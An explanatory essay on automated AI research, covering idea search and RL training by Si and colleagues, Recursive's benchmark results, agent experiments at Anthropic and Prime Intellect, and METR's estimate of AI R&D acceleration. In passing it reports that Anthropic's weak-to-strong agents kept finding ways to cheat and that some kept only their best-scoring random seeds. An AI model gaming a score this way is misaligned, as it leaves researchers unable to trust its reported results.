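The labels make the algorithmic ideas look somewhat better than they are. Opus's winning pre-training recipe combines a wider network, extra connections between layers and averaged weights with new values for half a dozen settings, and it beat Opus's best recipe that only tuned settings by just 0.006. The paper also lists simpler algorithmic ideas that Opus tried one at a time. The best of these reached 3.239 and most stayed around 3.25, hardly better than the baseline's 3.255. The large gains came from accumulating many changes over several rounds.

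An idea can also score well because of something else that changed with it. One of Sonnet's ideas was a "mathematical working memory", which saved formulas from correct answers and added relevant ones to later prompts. It scored 58.0%, ten points above the baseline. But the same edit raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 and specified the simpler update rule that had already worked. Since Sonnet reached 69.4% through tuning alone, the memory may have contributed nothing, or even done harm. A researcher would want to run the same settings with and without the memory.

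### A higher average and the same best idea

Search leaves the model itself unchanged. Si and colleagues also tried to train the model to produce better ideas, using RL with the executor's scores as the reward. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO, which was also the baseline for one of the research tasks. At each step the model wrote 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so a full batch occupied 1,024 GPUs.

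The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps on post-training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps on pre-training. The post-training figure of 0.343 means 34.3% accuracy, with failed runs counted as zero. But the score of the best idea in each batch moved up and down with no clear trend.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes ten ideas. Five crash and score 0, four score 45 and one scores 60, for an average of 24. After training, none crash, nine score 45 and one scores 60. The average nearly doubles to 46.5, but the best score is still 60. Another model writes eight ideas that crash, one that scores 45 and one that scores 70. Its average is only 11.5, but a lab should prefer this model because the lab can discard the failures and use the idea that scored 70.

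Discovery depends on the best idea a system produces. A chatbot's average matters because it has to give every user a decent answer, but a research system needs only one idea that works, as long as testing is affordable and the scores are reliable enough to identify it. In the search results, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for pre-training had an average loss of 3.894, much worse than the 3.254 of its tuning ideas, but they included its best result. Training that rewards a good average would steer a model away from these algorithmic ideas.

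This is roughly what happened to Qwen. Si and colleagues found that it had settled on two easy changes to the pre-training code. One replaced the method that keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale with a similar one, and the other averaged the model's weights over the course of training. These two changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Researchers call this mode collapse, which happens when a model narrows to a few similar outputs during training. Qwen's thinking before each idea also became shorter. Ideas that followed longer thinking ran successfully less often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training favoured short thinking.

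The reward favored safe ideas. On the pre-training task, a crash received 0, an idea that matched the baseline received 1/3.255, or 0.307, and the best idea from the entire evolutionary search would have received 1/3.141, or 0.318, which is less than 4% more than the baseline. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to receive a higher average reward than a change that always runs and improves nothing. The rise in average reward may also not reflect better ideas. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share that ran would have produced the whole gain.

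Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results brought no significant improvement. A bonus for length kept the model's thinking from getting shorter, but the reward stopped rising. A penalty for ideas that resembled the previous batch preserved variety, and scores rose about as much as they had without it. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the remedies may deserve a longer trial. Under all three, a breakthrough still earned little compared with what a crash lost.

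### What Si would try next

alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, scheduled an online talk by Si on the paper for 30 January 2026. alphaXiv's announcement used the paper's abstract, which gives the failure of RL as much space as the success of search. The plain-language summary of *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, likewise called feedback from experiments feasible and useful but described consistently producing new ideas as an open challenge.

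In the paper's discussion, Si and colleagues recommend testing whether the winning ideas still help with larger models and other data, and having the search optimise for this too. This seems their most urgent proposal. A recipe that wins on a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a short time limit may be useless to anyone training a large one, and Si and colleagues claim Sonnet's finding about GRPO only for their own setup.

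They also want learning methods that encourage exploration and use more than a single number from each experiment. The logs record how a run failed or where it started to improve, but the RL reward includes none of this. A more capable executor, able to use outside tools and install software, would test complicated ideas more fairly. It would not supply research judgment, however. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a pair of case studies from July 2026, found that agents could do the engineering but were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

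The last proposal is to reward ideas for being novel and interesting as well as effective. That might counteract the pull towards safe changes, but someone would first have to find a way to compute novelty and interest. Expert reviewers in 2024 missed a renamed copy of an existing method, and RL would reward an ideator for any wording that fooled an automatic judge.

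## How soon research might be automated

In the October 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked which thresholds Si expected automated research to reach, and how soon. The easier of the two Si named was a fully automated paper at a top conference, which Si thought was "not that far away". Si could already imagine ACL, a leading NLP conference, accepting papers based on the best AI-generated ideas from the 2024 study if a system could carry them out properly.

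The harder threshold was an automated paper that wins a best-paper award. Si hoped to see one before finishing the PhD in three or four years, or between late 2027 and late 2028. Si called this "an aggressive estimate" and described it as a goal. Si chose this threshold because the work aimed to exceed the average PhD student, and an award would show that a paper was much better than most papers accepted at top conferences.

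Labenz said this matched the timeline in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In one figure, Aschenbrenner placed an "automated Alec Radford" at around 2028. Si found that prospect exciting because many copies of such a researcher could greatly speed up AI's self-improvement. But the field has only one Radford, so Si had started with the average PhD student.

### The first papers through peer review

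The easier milestone was nearly met within a year. ACL 2025 accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main proceedings. People helped prepare the manuscript and, according to a table in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also took part in the internal review and the reply to the reviewers. Zochi therefore meets Si's threshold if only the research itself has to be automated, but not if the system has to do everything.

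A new version of Sakana's AI Scientist met a lower standard when one of the three manuscripts it produced for a workshop at ICLR 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. Its developers then withdrew the manuscript, as they had agreed beforehand. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions.

A single acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. Luck would matter less in meeting Si's harder milestone, which still relies on reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers would at least be judging finished work.

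### Si's results at Recursive

Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself, starting with AI research. Amazon announced a multi-year, $410 million collaboration in which its cloud division, AWS, will provide the company's infrastructure. Si is a founding member of Recursive and so has a stake in how the company's results look.

On 11 June 2026, Si posted what CLS called "preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system". Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which appeared the same day, gives three:

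| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: train a small language model on a small computing budget | Bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 (lower is better) | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench: speed up 235 GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the chips | Average score, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

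The NanoChat recipe reaches the old loss 1.3 times as fast, and the kernel result closes 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit. The speedrun gain is the smallest, at under 3%. According to Si's post, the same system achieved all three results without task-specific adaptation.

In January, Si's search cut the speedrun time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, starting from simple code. In June, Recursive cut a record that already stood at 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Most of the difference between 19.7 minutes and 77.5 seconds comes from improvements that other people had made, so it doesn't measure progress in Si's work. Saving 2.2 seconds on heavily optimised code may well be harder than halving the time of a slow baseline, but these times alone aren't enough to show that it is.

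Records like these also don't amount to self-improving AI. In a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's chief executive, Socher (2026), distinguished self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on NanoChat. All three tasks also have a score that a computer can calculate, which a lot of research lacks.

### Research with a score

The most impressive result on a scored problem comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic project whose agents kept finding ways to cheat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The strong model's main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

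They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

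The comparison favours the agents. They could invent methods, while the two researchers were tuning existing ones, and 800 hours is far more than two people can work in a week. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, so part of the 0.97 may reflect a chance fit to the test questions more than the quality of the method.

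Wen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' ideas elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though a second worked only on mathematics. They then tested a third idea on Anthropic's production systems with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the kind of test Si and colleagues had called for in January. The idea uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak model's labels. It had scored 0.78 in the small setting, but its half-point gain on Sonnet 4 was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

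Some of Wen and colleagues' findings also count against the pipeline in Si's 2025 lecture, where one model writes thousands of ideas and another system tests them. In development runs, they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than letting the agents come up with ideas as they experimented. The pool clustered around a few directions, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Si was right to distrust ideas that only sound good, but the remedy here was to have the same agents propose and test the ideas.

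The agents still depended on people for variety. They progressed faster and achieved better final results when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described direction. Without those directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, much as Qwen had settled on two easy changes in Si's RL experiment.

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical wherever a result can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving to the design of good tests. They also question whether AI needs research taste. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out to work, then trying enough different directions might work as well. This is a stronger version of Si's view that results should decide, and it has the same limit, since someone must be able to measure the results easily.

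### Research without one

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, described an experiment that tested agents where no such measure exists. Their team found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. Each group wrote its main research question without hinting at an answer. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and the open web to produce a paper. The original researchers reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

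They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the team's collaborators had forecast a median 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

The agents failed even though they could come up with ideas and handle the engineering. They debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all the collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original researchers had started with, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

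AI reviewers pointed out to the agents many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also disclose that they are known for doubting runaway self-improvement. One reader replied that the experiment had tested the surrounding software, OpenClaw, as much as the model, because that software affects how an agent tracks its goals and budget. The team had partly anticipated this by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. They saw most of the same failures, although this agent did find real data to work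 with and spent its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

If the weakness persists, it could slow everything else down. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

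times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of research a hundredfold. The whole then goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. With nine tenths of the work sped up, the figure is about nine. So the dispute is largely about how much of AI research consists of problems with a score, and whether progress has to wait for the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress on narrow goals such as efficiency but no explosion. They admit that they don't know whether open-ended research is on the critical path.

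### 153 attempts at a speedrun

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect looked more closely at what agents do when they have a score. It had 18 models make 153 attempts at a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun. Bakouch explained in *the era of (auto) research* (2026) that contestants in this variant may change only the optimizer, the part of the code that decides how each training step adjusts the weights. The score is the number of training steps, so making the code run faster doesn't help. Each attempt had eight high-end GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and get an average loss low enough that it was unlikely to be due to luck.

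The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. These figures are from each model's best run. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, which resembled published ones, but they differed in how they experimented. Weaker models gave up on a family of ideas after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to ideas that had failed, since a change that did nothing in one recipe might help in another. Fable 5 also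 tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helped together.

That is relevant to the open-ended experiment, where the agents' main fault was abandoning good hypotheses after poor tests. The two models in that experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, closed only 39.4% and 35.9% of the gap here. If better models have become more careful about negative results, they may also do better on open-ended questions, though nobody has shown this yet. Prime Intellect found no such improvement in originality, and couldn't tell whether this was because of the speedrun or the models.

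### The pace inside one company

These experiments all test agents working alone, but a company can benefit from AI much sooner, with people choosing the problems and agents doing much of the work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, tried to measure this benefit at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

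METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index of many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, without that contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

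Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues studied publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

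The doubling is evidence against the idea that open-ended research must hold everything else back, because Anthropic's researchers presumably face open-ended questions too and the company still sped up. But it doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan. They expect fast progress on well-specified tasks, which are the kind METR measured, and under Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible even if AI has sped up only half of the work.

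What happens next depends on whether faster research produces better AI researchers, which would speed up research again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought full self-improvement might be less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

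If Cotra's extrapolation is right, superintelligence will arrive at about the earliest date by which Si had hoped for a single prize-winning paper. But the extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, and one doubling over about a year can't show that it will, especially when the low end of the uncertainty range is close to no change.
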